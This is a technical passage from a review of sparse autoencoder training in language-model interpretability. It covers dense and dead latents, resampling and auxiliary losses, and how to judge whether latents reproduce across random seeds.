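To test whether latents track position, the researchers projected the activation vectors from 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens onto each latent's decoder direction and correlated the result with the three distances. Using the projection instead of the latent's own value lets the test detect a signal even where the latent is inactive. Adding newlines that didn't mark a real paragraph break made no difference to a paragraph-tracking latent at layer 5, so the distance from the last newline is only a proxy for what this latent tracks.

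**Entropy** measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The model's final matrix, the unembedding, turns the residual stream into a score for each token. Some directions hardly affect these scores but can still affect the model's confidence, because RMSNorm first rescales the whole vector to a fixed length. Suppose the part that affects the scores has length 3 and a perpendicular part that doesn't has length 4. The whole vector has length 5, so rescaling it to length 1 shrinks the first part to 0.6. Without the perpendicular part, the first part would have length 1 and the differences between scores would be 1.67 times as large, so the model would be more confident and its entropy lower.

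At layer 25, only 0.4% of latents passed this test, but three-quarters of those were dense, accounting for 40% of the autoencoder's dense latents. When Sun and colleagues removed the information along one pair's direction, entropy fell, but it changed much less when they held the rescaling fixed, which supports the mechanism just described. Some other latents in this class had almost no effect on entropy, so passing the geometric test doesn't establish that a latent has this function.

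The first-letter test found 114 latents at layer 25, of which only 21 were dense. One latent with a density of 0.16 promotes tokens that start with R, while another with a density of 0.006 promotes tokens that start with "br". Both seem to have the same kind of function, so the density cut-off of 0.1 doesn't separate meaningful latents from noise.

In the part-of-speech test, both the predictor and the outcome are yes-or-no values, so the AUC is the average of two rates. If 80% of a latent's active tokens are meaningful words and 70% of its inactive tokens are not, the AUC is 0.75. Many dense latents in early layers reached about 0.8 on text from the Brown corpus.

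The principal-component test makes it less likely that dense latents simply form wherever variance is greatest. One antipodal pair consistently reconstructed most of the first principal component, but the other dense latents did not lie mainly in the top five components. However, the test used different autoencoders from the retraining experiment.

**Context-binding latents** stay active over long stretches of text, and their apparent meaning changes from one text to another. Sun and colleagues had Gemma continue a text while they pushed its activations towards one latent of a pair, and a second language model judged which latent's examples the continuation resembled. For the best pairs in layers 12 to 17, the judge rated 2–5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, but 53–80% when they came from other texts. This fits the idea that the model uses these directions to track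 the current topic, whatever it is. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it's difficult to rule out a general property that nobody has managed to describe.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) examines the ten densest units in a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse network that predicts the outputs of a model's MLP layers instead of reconstructing its own input. The researchers found plausible meanings for six of them, including content words, newlines and commas. They suspect that all ten have a role, because they might have expected the units to split into sparser ones in a transcoder with 30 million units, and this didn't happen. They found no antipodal pairs, so a dense unit without a partner is not a warning sign in a transcoder.

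### How the number changes from layer to layer

Sun and colleagues plotted the share of latents in each layer with a density above 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. In layers 0 to 4, the shares above 0.05 and 0.1 rise and fall sharply, but the shares above 0.2 and 0.3 do not. All four shares are very stable from layer 5 to layer 23, then rise in the last two layers, where first-letter and entropy latents appear.

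They attribute the early spikes to variability in autoencoder training, but also say that most of the latents responsible are part-of-speech latents, which seem to track something real. Both can be true if the latents have densities close to a cut-off. A latent with a density of 0.11 in one layer and 0.09 in the next falls below a cut-off of 0.1 even if it tracks the same signal in both. Retraining the early-layer autoencoders would test this explanation, and plotting several cut-offs already shows the problem.

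The direction of the dense subspace changes with depth too. The researchers measured the angles between the subspaces of different layers, using latents with a density above 0.2. Layers 0 to 4 had similar subspaces, and so did layers 10 to 22, while the last few layers differed from all the earlier ones. Subspaces spanned by 100 random non-dense latents were almost perpendicular between every pair of layers. Two layers can therefore have similar numbers of dense latents that come from different signals.

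### Training dense latents away

Smith and colleagues started from the opposite concern, that dense latents often seem uninterpretable and may be worth removing. They added a term to the JumpReLU penalty that grows with the square of each latent's density. A penalty of this kind can be written as

$$\lambda \sum_i f_i\left(1 + \frac{f_i}{f_0}\right),$$

where $f_i$ is the density of latent $i$ and $f_0$ sets the density at which the extra term becomes important. With $f_0 = 0.1$, a latent with a density of 0.001 costs only 1% more than under the ordinary penalty, but one with a density of 0.5 costs six times as much.

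In autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, the new penalty largely eliminated high-density latents and hardly changed the rest of the density distribution. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with the ordinary JumpReLU penalty at the same L0, but it still compared well with TopK and gated autoencoders.

The effect on interpretability depends on how one averages the scores. Suppose 15,950 sparse latents each score 0.8, 50 dense latents each score 0.2, and each group supplies half of all activations. The ordinary average is 0.798, which barely reflects the dense latents. Weighting each latent by its density gives 0.5. Smith and colleagues found no clear pattern in the unweighted scores, but when they weighted the scores, the new penalty tended to beat the ordinary JumpReLU penalty. At low L0, gated autoencoders seemed to score best.

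These results are consistent with the retraining experiment. Sun and colleagues removed a signal from the activations, while Smith and colleagues left the signal in place and penalised the use of dense latents to represent it. The autoencoder could respond by dividing the signal among sparser latents. In the formula above, with $\lambda = 1$ and $f_0 = 0.1$, one latent with a density of 0.5 incurs a penalty of 3, but ten latents with a density of 0.05 incur a total penalty of 0.75. Smith and colleagues, who present the method as a proof of concept, raise this possibility and say that it would amount to hiding the problem. In the discussion of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, a reader objected that the penalty might break up real dense subspaces, and one of the researchers agreed that this was quite plausible. One way to check would be to measure how many of the new sparse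 latents lie within the old dense subspace.

The evidence that dense latents often reflect real structure in the activations is fairly strong, but it doesn't justify assuming that any particular dense latent is meaningful. Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents they found. They suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse features, but have no reliable way to identify those. Their interpretations also come mainly from one model, with one width and one sparsity setting per layer.

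### Testing one suspicious latent

Suppose an autoencoder has a latent with a density of 0.42 that nobody can explain. The easiest check is whether its density falls with more training. If doubling the token count lowers it to 0.25, the original figure was partly due to unfinished training, and there is little point in interpreting the latent until its density settles. If the density stays at 0.42, a short run is a less likely explanation, but a badly chosen $k$ or penalty is still possible. For JumpReLU, the comparison may have to extend past a billion tokens. The forum post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* reports that, in its author's experience with DeepMind's original method, L0 hardly drops before then. If the density is the same at 200 and 400 million tokens, it could be that the fall hasn't begun.

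Next, the researcher can train an autoencoder with another seed and check whether the latent's direction recurs. If the second run has a close match, the direction is unlikely to be an accident of the starting weights. If there is no single match, the researcher can calculate what share of the direction's squared length lies in the second run's dense subspace. A share of 0.9 would be far above chance, since a random direction in 2,304 dimensions has about 2% of its squared length in a given 50-dimensional subspace. That result would be evidence that the subspace is real, but not that this latent has a separate meaning. If neither the direction nor the subspace recurs, the latent is probably an artefact of the first run rather than a feature of the model.

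A latent that recurs in both runs could still come from their shared training settings. One can test this by adapting Sun and colleagues' experiment to remove the latent's direction from the activations and retrain the SAE. If a similarly dense latent then appears along an unrelated direction, the shared settings become the more likely cause.

The third question is whether the latent tracks a measurable signal, such as position or part of speech. The researcher should subtract the antipodal partner's value from the latent's own and treat the pair as one quantity. They should choose the signal on one set of texts and confirm the correlation on another, because testing enough signals will turn up a correlation by chance. Running the same test on random directions shows how much of the correlation any direction would pick up. A correlation that passes these checks shows that the activations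 carry the signal along this direction. Finding no correlation is only weak evidence of an artefact, because many dense latents remain unexplained.

Finally, the researcher can hold the activation vector's component along the latent's line constant and measure how the model's predictions change. This also removes the partner's contribution. The component's average is usually a better constant than zero, because zero would also remove any shared offset. Sun and colleagues compared their entropy results with those for 50 randomly selected latents. A stricter comparison would use changes of the same size in realistic directions, as Lee and Heimersheim did for reconstruction errors.

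A large effect is weak evidence on its own, because even a barely trained latent can point along a direction that matters to the model. This test is therefore informative only after the earlier ones. The strongest result is a specific effect that fits the signal from the third question, such as a position latent whose removal makes the model misjudge where sentences end. If the predictions change no more than in the comparison, the direction may still carry a real signal that the model doesn't use on these texts. The researcher could then report the latent's density as a fact about the activations, but would have no evidence that the latent has a function in the model.

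## Dead and rarely active features

In contrast to dense latents, some latents are almost never active. They add to the autoencoder's width but describe little or nothing, so they can also make a count of latents misleading. Their number depends heavily on the training recipe.

### How a latent stops learning

In a ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty, let $a_i = w_i \cdot (x - b_{dec}) + b_i$ be the value of latent $i$ before the ReLU and $z_i$ its value afterwards. On a single token, the gradients for its encoder direction $w_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$ are

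$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = \mathbf{1}[a_i > 0]\,\big(\lambda - 2\,d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x})\big)(x - b_{dec}), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial d_i} = -2\,z_i\,(x - \hat{x}).$$

The factor $\mathbf{1}[a_i > 0]$ is 1 when the latent is active and 0 otherwise. Both gradients are zero when the latent is inactive, so they cannot improve the directions of a latent that is inactive on every token.

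Some latents die gradually. If a latent's decoder direction doesn't reduce the reconstruction error enough to offset the sparsity penalty, each activation produces an update that makes the next activation less likely. As the latent activates less often, it is also updated less often, so the last stretch before death can take a very long time. This may be why Bricken and colleagues found that more of their rarest latents died when they trained for more steps.

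Others are dead before the first update, because the shared mean of the activations keeps their values below zero. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* derives that the share of latents that are never positive in a sample of 100,000 tokens is about $\Phi(-4.26/r)$, where $r$ is, as before, the length of the mean relative to the spread around it. This share is close to zero at $r = 1$, 8% at $r = 3$ and 39% at $r = 15$. TopK adds a second cause of death, since a latent with positive values may never rank among the $k$ largest. With 64 active latents out of 8,192, the paper's formula for TopK gives 84% dead at $r = 3$ and 98% at $r = 15$.

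Dead latents can revive because the rest of the autoencoder keeps changing. A latent that was never in the TopK may enter it when the values of other latents shrink. A latent whose values are always negative can revive only once $b_{dec}$ has moved far enough towards the mean, which takes much longer. With a large offset, 75–90% of latents in the paper's experiments were still dead after two million steps. On the protein-structure model AlphaFold3, subtracting the mean from the data beforehand cut the share of latents dead at the start from 98% to under 5%.

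### The effect on feature counts

For another protein model, ESM3, the same paper reports that autoencoders trained with identical settings had over 80% dead latents in early layers but under 20% in later ones. If each autoencoder had 16,384 latents, an early layer would have fewer than 3,300 live latents and a later one more than 13,100. The size of the offset predicts much of this kind of variation but doesn't measure how many features a layer has, so the difference in live latents does not show that the later layer represents four times as many features.

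An autoencoder's width is also an unreliable count of its features, because many of its latents can be dead. Gao and colleagues cite an Anthropic autoencoder with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive.

### How many tokens it takes to call a latent dead

By the formula given earlier, the probability that a latent with density $p$ is never active in $N$ independent tokens is about $e^{-pN}$. Setting this to 0.05 gives $p \approx 3/N$. So if a latent is never active in a million tokens, we can only conclude with 95% confidence that its density is below about three in a million. Ruling out a density of one in a million takes about 3 million tokens.

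That is enough to judge one latent but not to count the dead ones. Suppose all 16,384 latents in an autoencoder have a density of one in a million. After 3 million tokens, about 816 of them would still look dead, and it would take about 9.7 million tokens to bring the expected number below one. Clustered activations increase the number of tokens needed. If a latent is active 20 times in each document where its topic comes up, the independent events are 20 times rarer than the activations, so 60 million tokens are needed instead of 3 million.

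Published definitions of a "dead" feature differ by a factor of several hundred in how many tokens the feature must go without activating. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, use 10,000 training steps, so the equivalent number of tokens depends on the batch size.

| Study | Inactive for | Density not ruled out, per million tokens |
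|---|---|---|
| The Othello study described earlier | 50,000 inputs | 60 |
| Chaudhry and colleagues, artificial data | 2.6 million inputs | 1.2 |
| Gao and colleagues | 10 million tokens | 0.3 |
| Chaudhry and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 41 million tokens | 0.07 |

A latent that is active once in 500,000 tokens would probably be dead by the first definition and alive by the others.

### Resampling

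Bricken and colleagues dealt with dead latents by resampling them, as follows:

1. At fixed points in the run, find the latents that have been inactive for a set number of steps.
2. Measure the reconstruction loss on a large sample of activation vectors.
3. For each dead latent, draw one vector from the sample, favouring vectors with a high loss.
4. Point the latent's decoder and encoder directions at that vector, make the encoder direction fairly short so that the latent starts with small values, and set its encoder bias to zero.
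5. Clear the optimiser's running averages for the changed weights.

With a zero bias, reset latents have the same problem as those in an untrained autoencoder. If the data are centred, each one is active on roughly half of all tokens. Suppose 6,000 of 16,384 ReLU latents are dead and L0 is 60. Resetting them raises L0 to about 3,060 and adds 6,000 dense latents. The dead count falls to zero at the same time and stays low for a while, because no reset latent has existed long enough to be counted as dead again. A checkpoint saved at this point would make the layer appear full of always-on features, with no dead latents. The excess L0 tends to disappear quickly, but the full set of latents takes longer to settle. With TopK, L0 can't rise, so this warning sign is missing.

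Resampling can also make two runs look alike, as in the brief jump in decoder similarity to 0.888 described earlier. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* calls this "phantom consistency" and attributes it to the training dynamics. About 84% of latents must have had nearly exact counterparts in the other run if the spike occurred in the paper's small arithmetic transformer, where the chance level is about 0.30, and the remaining latents were still at chance. That is plausible if most latents had just been reset. Arithmetic modulo 113 has only 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, so two runs could easily draw the same badly reconstructed inputs. A language model produces far more varied activations, so the spike may be smaller there. Computing the similarity separately for reset latents and for the rest would test this explanation.

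Gao and colleagues resampled four times during each of their ReLU baseline runs. In such a run, the most useful checkpoints are those saved just before each resampling, because the latents have had the most time to settle.

### The auxiliary loss

Gao and colleagues avoid sudden resets in their TopK autoencoders by giving dead latents a training task of their own. During training they flag each latent that has been inactive for 10 million tokens. For each activation vector they compute the error left by the ordinary reconstruction, $e = x - \hat{x}$. They then select the flagged latents with the largest values, typically 512 of them, and use only these to build an estimate $\hat{e}$ of the error. The total loss becomes

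$$\mathcal{L} + \alpha\,\|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2,$$

with $\alpha$ typically 1/32. The extra term sends a gradient to latents that the main loss can't reach, and adds about 10% to the computing cost. Gao and colleagues also start each encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction. Without any remedy they found up to 90% of latents dead, but with both measures only 7% were dead in their autoencoder with 16 million latents.

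The auxiliary loss works less well when the activations have a large offset. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* found that the loss speeds up the revival of latents that lose the TopK competition, but not of latents whose values are always negative. A likely reason is that Gao and colleagues' code also applies a ReLU, so a latent with a negative value contributes nothing to $\hat{e}$ and still gets no gradient.

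A low dead count is also weaker evidence of a healthy autoencoder than it seems, because a latent counts as alive if it activates just once in 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues noticed, though only anecdotally, that the dead count fell when they lowered the learning rate of autoencoders trained for the best loss at a given amount of computation. Checkpoints from before and after learning-rate decay could therefore have different numbers of live latents solely because the learning rate changed.

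### The rare cluster in Nanda's replication

The rare latents that Neel Nanda found in 2023 show that an artefact of training can recur across seeds. About 60% of the latents in his autoencoder had densities below one in 10,000. Nearly all of these rare latents had encoder directions with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to their mean, and the mean directions from two seeds had a cosine similarity of 0.96. Removing all the rare latents lowered loss recovered only from 92% to 91%, and Nanda could not find a meaning for the shared direction.

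He also tried to prevent the cluster by keeping the autoencoder's weights perpendicular to that direction throughout training, but a new cluster of rarely active features formed along a different direction. If the original cluster had existed to represent one particular feature, blocking that feature's direction should have prevented a cluster from forming.

Anthropic offered a potential explanation in informal research notes from February 2024. The rare latents put almost all their encoder weight on a few of the language model's neurons that are weakly active on all text. After the encoder subtracts the decoder bias, each of these neurons gives the latent a nearly constant, nonzero input. A weight of the opposite sign lowers the latent's value by a nearly fixed amount on every token, as a negative bias would.

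The gradient given earlier shows why such latents would end up aligned. When a latent isn't useful, each update moves its encoder direction away from the current input $x - b_{dec}$. Over many updates, the parts of the input that vary between tokens tend to cancel, but the constant part accumulates and pushes every failing latent the same way. A second seed leads to much the same direction because the model is the same, and so is the constant part of the input. Anthropic concluded that the cluster seems to result only from the L1 penalty killing latents before they find a useful direction.

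On this account, Nanda was partly right that the direction reflected something true about the model, because it depends on which neurons are weakly active everywhere. But the latents aren't features, since their decoder directions were, as Anthropic notes, indistinguishable from random. Comparing seeds by encoder direction alone would have counted more than half of this autoencoder's latents as reproducible. Requiring the decoder directions to match as well would have rejected the cluster.

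The cluster's density also changed during training. Nanda reset the rarest latents every 120 million tokens, and after about 1.6 billion tokens the cluster's density began to rise. By 2 billion tokens, most of its latents were above the reset cut-off of one in 100,000. A count of rare latents would therefore have differed between 1 billion and 2 billion tokens, although the language model had not changed.

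### Feature starvation

Chaudhry and colleagues argue that dead latents, which they call feature starvation, have a deeper cause than a shortage of varied data. An L1 autoencoder is trained to find the best sparse combination of decoder directions in a single step. When many decoder directions are nearly parallel, a tiny change in the activation vector can abruptly change which latents form the best combination. They argue that a one-layer encoder can't reproduce these abrupt changes, so training pushes the affected latents below zero, where they stay.

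Their remedy adds a penalty on the squared values of the latents and gives each latent its own L1 weight. They prove that, if those L1 weights are held fixed, the ideal code changes by at most $1/(2\sqrt{2\lambda_2})$ times the change in the input, where $\lambda_2$ is the weight of the squared penalty. This guarantee is loose at the $\lambda_2$ of 0.0001 that they used for Llama, where the code can change by up to 35 times as much as the input.

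They compared this design with TopK at similar values of L0:

| Data | L0 | Dead, TopK | Dead, new design | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, new design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, nearly parallel directions | 16 | 97.7% | 40.9% | 0.470 | 0.507 |
| Pythia 70M | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.680 | 0.632 |
| Pythia 70M | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.760 | 0.719 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.505 | 0.199 |
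| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.656 | 0.469 |

The new design usually keeps more latents alive, but it reconstructs activations less well on both language models, and an explained variance of 0.199 is very low. Chaudhry and colleagues deliberately trained the TopK autoencoders without an auxiliary loss to compare the designs without such aids, so the comparison doesn't show that the new design beats TopK as people normally train it. TopK also has no L1 penalty, so its dead latents are not direct evidence for a theory about that penalty.

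The artificial data also have a large offset. Chaudhry and colleagues made the directions nearly parallel by giving them all a large common component, and these components add up because every active feature has a positive value. From their recipe, $r$ comes to roughly 9 with nearly parallel directions and 0.1 with independent ones. At the higher value, the offset formula would predict that about 95% of TopK latents are dead before training begins, close to the 97.7% they measured at the end. They start the decoder bias at zero and describe no centring step, so the offset could explain much of what they attribute to unstable geometry. Repeating the experiment on centred data would separate the two explanations.

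It is unclear whether longer training would fix starvation, because the results cover only one training length per model, about 205 million tokens for Pythia and 400 million for Llama. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest that some of the remaining inactivity on Llama may come from runs too short to activate very specialised latents. This could be true of some latents, but the inactive 55% of that autoencoder is about 72,600 latents, and nearly all of them would need densities below about one in ten million to stay inactive for 41 million tokens. If a large offset is responsible instead, the two-million-step results suggest that extra training would help only very slowly, and centring the data would take much less compute.

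## Repeating the run with different random seeds

Training the same autoencoder again with a different random seed shows which results depend on the seed. If a latent has no counterpart in the second run, there is little reason to treat it as a distinct unit of the language model. A layer statistic, such as the number of dead latents, can stay the same even when the individual latents change, so it needs a separate comparison.

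### What should differ between runs

The cleanest comparison changes only the starting weights, as Paulo and Belrose did, and later Gerasimov and colleagues. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), the seed also determined the sample of text, and the paper reports that training at layers 2, 6 and 10 was robust to two seeds. Agreement between seeds is stronger evidence in that design because it holds across different data, but disagreement could come from either the starting weights or the text.

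It is also worth checking that the seeds differ. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Another group had paired latents between adjacent Gemma layers, and Paulo and Belrose think its success probably depended on the shared seed.

### Two ways to pair latents

Best-match pairing, on which the mean max cosine similarity is based, can give several latents in run A the same partner in run B. One-to-one pairing uses every latent once and maximises the total similarity. It is often called Hungarian pairing, after the algorithm that finds it. Suppose that two runs have three latents each, with these decoder cosines:

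| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.90 |

Best-match pairing matches both A1 and A2 to B1, and A3 to B3. The mean cosine is 0.90, and all three latents pass the usual cut-off of 0.7. One-to-one pairing must match A2 to the weaker partner B2, so the mean falls to 0.82 and only two latents pass. Run A seems to have two latents where run B has one, and best-match pairing hides this difference.

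Best-match pairing also depends on the direction of the comparison. When the comparison starts from run B, the best matches in this example average 0.82 instead of 0.90. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* deals with this by averaging both directions.

The two methods usually give similar results on real autoencoders. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 97.8% of the latents matched by at least one method were matched by both, and Paulo and Belrose found that the two methods matched almost the same share of latents.

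Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a one-to-one measure called the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC. For two autoencoders with $m$ latents each, it is

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A,B) = \frac{1}{m}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big|\cos\big(d_i^{A}, d_{\pi(i)}^{B}\big)\big|,$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. In the example it is 0.82.

The absolute value comes from independent component analysis, where a component's sign is arbitrary. A latent's sign matters, so this measure wrongly counts two latents that point in opposite directions as a perfect match. Signed cosines are safer for layers with many antipodal dense latents.

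### How similar random directions are

Even unrelated autoencoders have some similar latents, because each latent has thousands of possible partners. Fix one decoder direction and draw another at random in $d$ dimensions. Their cosine is roughly normal, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the probability that it exceeds $t$ is roughly $e^{-dt^2/2}$. Among $m$ random directions, about $m\,e^{-dt^2/2}$ have a cosine above $t$. The best match lies near the value of $t$ at which this number falls to one:

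$$m\,e^{-dt^2/2} = 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{d}}.$$

The mean best cosine expected by chance is about 0.09 with 16,384 latents in 2,304 dimensions and about 0.31 with 512 latents in 128 dimensions. A measured value of 0.31 would therefore be more than three times chance in the first case but no evidence of agreement in the second.

The formula overestimates somewhat because the true probability of a large cosine is smaller than $e^{-dt^2/2}$. A more exact calculation gives 0.083 and 0.27. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* derives a refined formula from the statistics of the largest of many random cosines. That formula's predictions were within 0.03% of simulated values for dimensions from 128 to 1,024.

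*PhysSAE* (2026), which studies neural networks that solve differential equations, reports a mean matched cosine of about 0.35 between autoencoders trained with different seeds, and interprets this as evidence that the seeds find different but equally valid decompositions. Depending on the size of the autoencoder, 0.35 may not show any agreement. For 512 latents in 64 dimensions, random directions would have a mean best cosine of about 0.37.

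The share of latents with a similarity above 0.7 hardly needs a correction for chance, because random directions in 128 or more dimensions almost never reach that value. The mean similarity does need a correction, and a baseline from uniformly random directions may be too low, because trained decoder directions tend to concentrate where the activations vary most. If they effectively occupied only 300 of 2,304 dimensions, the formula would give a chance similarity of 0.25 instead of 0.09. Two autoencoders could then reach a mean similarity of 0.2 just by learning which directions the activations occupy, without sharing any latents.

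### Comparing when latents are active

Decoder cosines compare what two latents add to the reconstruction, but not when they add it. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, measure the similarity of activations as

$$\rho(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_j z_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]\;\mathbb{E}[z_k^2]}},$$

where $z_j$ and $z_k$ are the values of a latent in each run on the same tokens. They prove that this measure and decoder similarity can disagree completely, even if both autoencoders reconstruct perfectly.

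For example, suppose each run has two latents with the same decoder direction, one active on English text and the other on French. The English latent of run A and the French latent of run B have a decoder cosine of 1 but are never active together, so $\rho$ is 0. Conversely, if two features always occur together with equal strength, a latent for one in run A and a latent for the other in run B would have $\rho = 1$, even if their decoder directions were at right angles.

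Intermediate values of $\rho$ can indicate splitting. If several latents in run B divide the activations of one latent in run A between them, the run A latent's $\rho$ with each of them is the square root of that latent's share of the squared activation. An even split gives 0.71 for two latents and 0.5 for four.

$\rho$ can overstate the similarity of dense latents because it does not subtract the average activation. Two independent latents that are each active on half of all tokens, each with a constant value when active, have $\rho = 0.5$. Their correlation is zero, so correlation is the better measure for dense latents.

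Latents matched across seeds can also differ in their effect on the model. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many matched pairs have the same effect on the output, as well as how many have high decoder cosine similarity. On DINOv2, an image model, the share of pairs that passed the paper's output test rose from layer 6 to layer 11. High cosine similarity can therefore be better evidence of a shared function in some layers than in others.

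### How many latents recur

The 42% overlap described earlier came from comparing two runs. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more, and about 35% of a run's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same independent 42% chance of recurring in each run, only about 1% would have been missing from all eight, so latents differ greatly in how likely they are to recur. The share of latents found in only one run fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

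A latent that doesn't recur with a different seed can still have a clear meaning. One such latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation distinguished active from inactive examples with 87% accuracy. The latent it was matched with in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to something else. On average, though, latents found in more seeds had better explanation scores.

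Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in wider autoencoders and at larger values of $k$. They also found that ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK ones, even at similar sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same pattern for $k$ and for the two designs at layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents:

| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Recur in at most 5% of runs | Recur in at least 95% of runs |
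|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |

The ReLU autoencoder is the most reproducible but reconstructs worst, so agreement between seeds doesn't measure overall quality. Small differences in these shares also shouldn't carry much weight, because another table in the paper gives 8.0% and 44.7% for what appears to be the same TopK setting with $k = 64$.

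The effect of width is less consistent. At layer 4 of GPT-2, quadrupling the width to 65,536 lowered the share of latents that almost never recur from 22% to 9%. At layer 7 of Pythia-160M, the same change raised it from 6% to 47%, while layers 4 and 10 of that model had 5% and 11% at the larger width. Judging from the wide autoencoders alone, layer 7 might represent text in an unusually unstable way, or its autoencoders may have needed longer training than the others. The final shares can't distinguish between these explanations.

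Song and colleagues are more optimistic about agreement. They trained autoencoders with 16,384 latents on 500 million tokens of Pythia-160M activations and measured a PW-MCC of about 0.80 for TopK, well above the chance level of roughly 0.16. This is compatible with the 42% overlap because PW-MCC is a mean cosine, a much looser test than requiring both the encoder and the decoder to match. Their autoencoders were also half as wide and used activations from a different part of the model. For each design they chose the settings with the highest PW-MCC, so ordinary runs may agree less.

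They also ranked TopK above ReLU, while the other two studies found the reverse. This may be because their ReLU autoencoders had many rarely active latents, which matched poorly and pulled down the mean. Which design is more reproducible therefore seems to depend on the training recipe and how a study counts rare latents.

Activation density affected agreement within a single autoencoder too. In the TopK runs, latents active at most 2.4 times per million tokens had a mean cosine similarity of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for the 33 latents with densities between about 0.03 and 0.59. The pattern was less regular for Paulo and Belrose. Their most active latents recurred in every run and their rarest in none, but many latents that failed to recur were active more often than the average latent that recurred in every run.

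### Different latents in the same subspace

Two tests support the earlier finding that latents which fail to recur lie in subspaces that do recur. In the first, Gerasimov and colleagues found the main directions among the decoder directions of these latents in each run. One run's main directions explained the decoder directions of such latents in another run nearly as well as that other run's own main directions did.

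The strength of this evidence depends on the size of the subspace. The unstable latents filled 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, as measured by effective rank, compared with about 80% for an equal number of stable ones. A subspace of 450 to 500 dimensions would contain about 60% of a random direction's squared length, so some overlap between runs is inevitable. The activations also vary more along some directions than others, which could make the subspaces of any two runs similar.

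A second test partly answers this objection. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions alone, and it worked about as well on another seed as on the one it was trained on. If the overlap came only from variance common to all latents, the classifier could not have distinguished the unstable ones from the rest. The unstable latents therefore seem to occupy a characteristic region, though a fairly large one.

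An artificial example shows how such a region can produce disagreement between runs. Gerasimov and colleagues placed 80 features in general directions in 32 dimensions and confined another 20 to a single plane. Each artificial activation vector was the sum of eight features. TopK autoencoders recovered the 80 general features in nearly every run, but the features in the plane had only about a 25% chance of recurring. The plane itself recurred more consistently than expected by chance. The researchers say this mechanism could explain unstable latents in language models, but that they haven't shown it explains all of them.

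In GPT-2, the latents that did not recur mattered less on average. Masking them damaged reconstruction and next-token predictions less than masking stable latents did, even when four times as many were masked to allow for their lower densities. Their explanations mentioned substrings in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable latents. Conclusions about a layer's main signals are therefore less likely to depend on the seed than conclusions about a particular spelling pattern.

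### Too little training or several good solutions

Low agreement can mean that training stopped too early or that several sets of latents fit the activations equally well. Both can produce the same similarity score. Suppose two layers each have 60% of their latents matched after 2 billion tokens. In one layer the share was 35% at 500 million tokens and 48% at 1 billion, while in the other it was 58% and then 59%. More training would probably help the first layer but do little for the second.

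This is why the comparison needs checkpoints from both runs. In Song and colleagues' curves, BatchTopK began with lower agreement than a gated design but later overtook it, and its agreement was still rising after 250,000 steps. A comparison early in training would have ranked the two designs in the wrong order. A flat curve is most informative after a clear rise, because the S-curve described earlier is also flat at its start.

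Runs can still disagree even when the autoencoders have learned the right features. Song and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders with 160 latents on artificial data that had only 80 features. The latents matched the true features with a mean cosine of 0.95, but PW-MCC between runs was only 0.77. The first score covers only the 80 latents paired with a true feature, while the second averages over all 160. If those 80 latents also matched at 0.95 between runs, the other 80 would average about 0.59. The surplus latents could account for most of the disagreement, and longer training would not necessarily bring them to the same solution in every run.

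Song and colleagues also argue that runs can in principle agree. A sparse coding theorem from the 2010s shows that the solution can be unique, up to the order and scale of the latents, if the autoencoder reconstructs every vector perfectly from $k$ latents and no two different sets of $k$ latent values give the same vector.

The guarantee relies on $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ suitable vectors, about $10^{363}$ for 16,384 latents and $k = 64$. Real autoencoders also leave some reconstruction error. The theorem shows that disagreement isn't inevitable, but we can't use it to judge whether a particular run should have agreed with its repeat.

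### When agreement is misleading

Shared training settings can make an artefact recur with every seed, as happened with the cluster of rare features in Nanda's replication. Changing the sparsity penalty or the architecture might expose it. Two runs can also produce similar results because they were trained on the same text.

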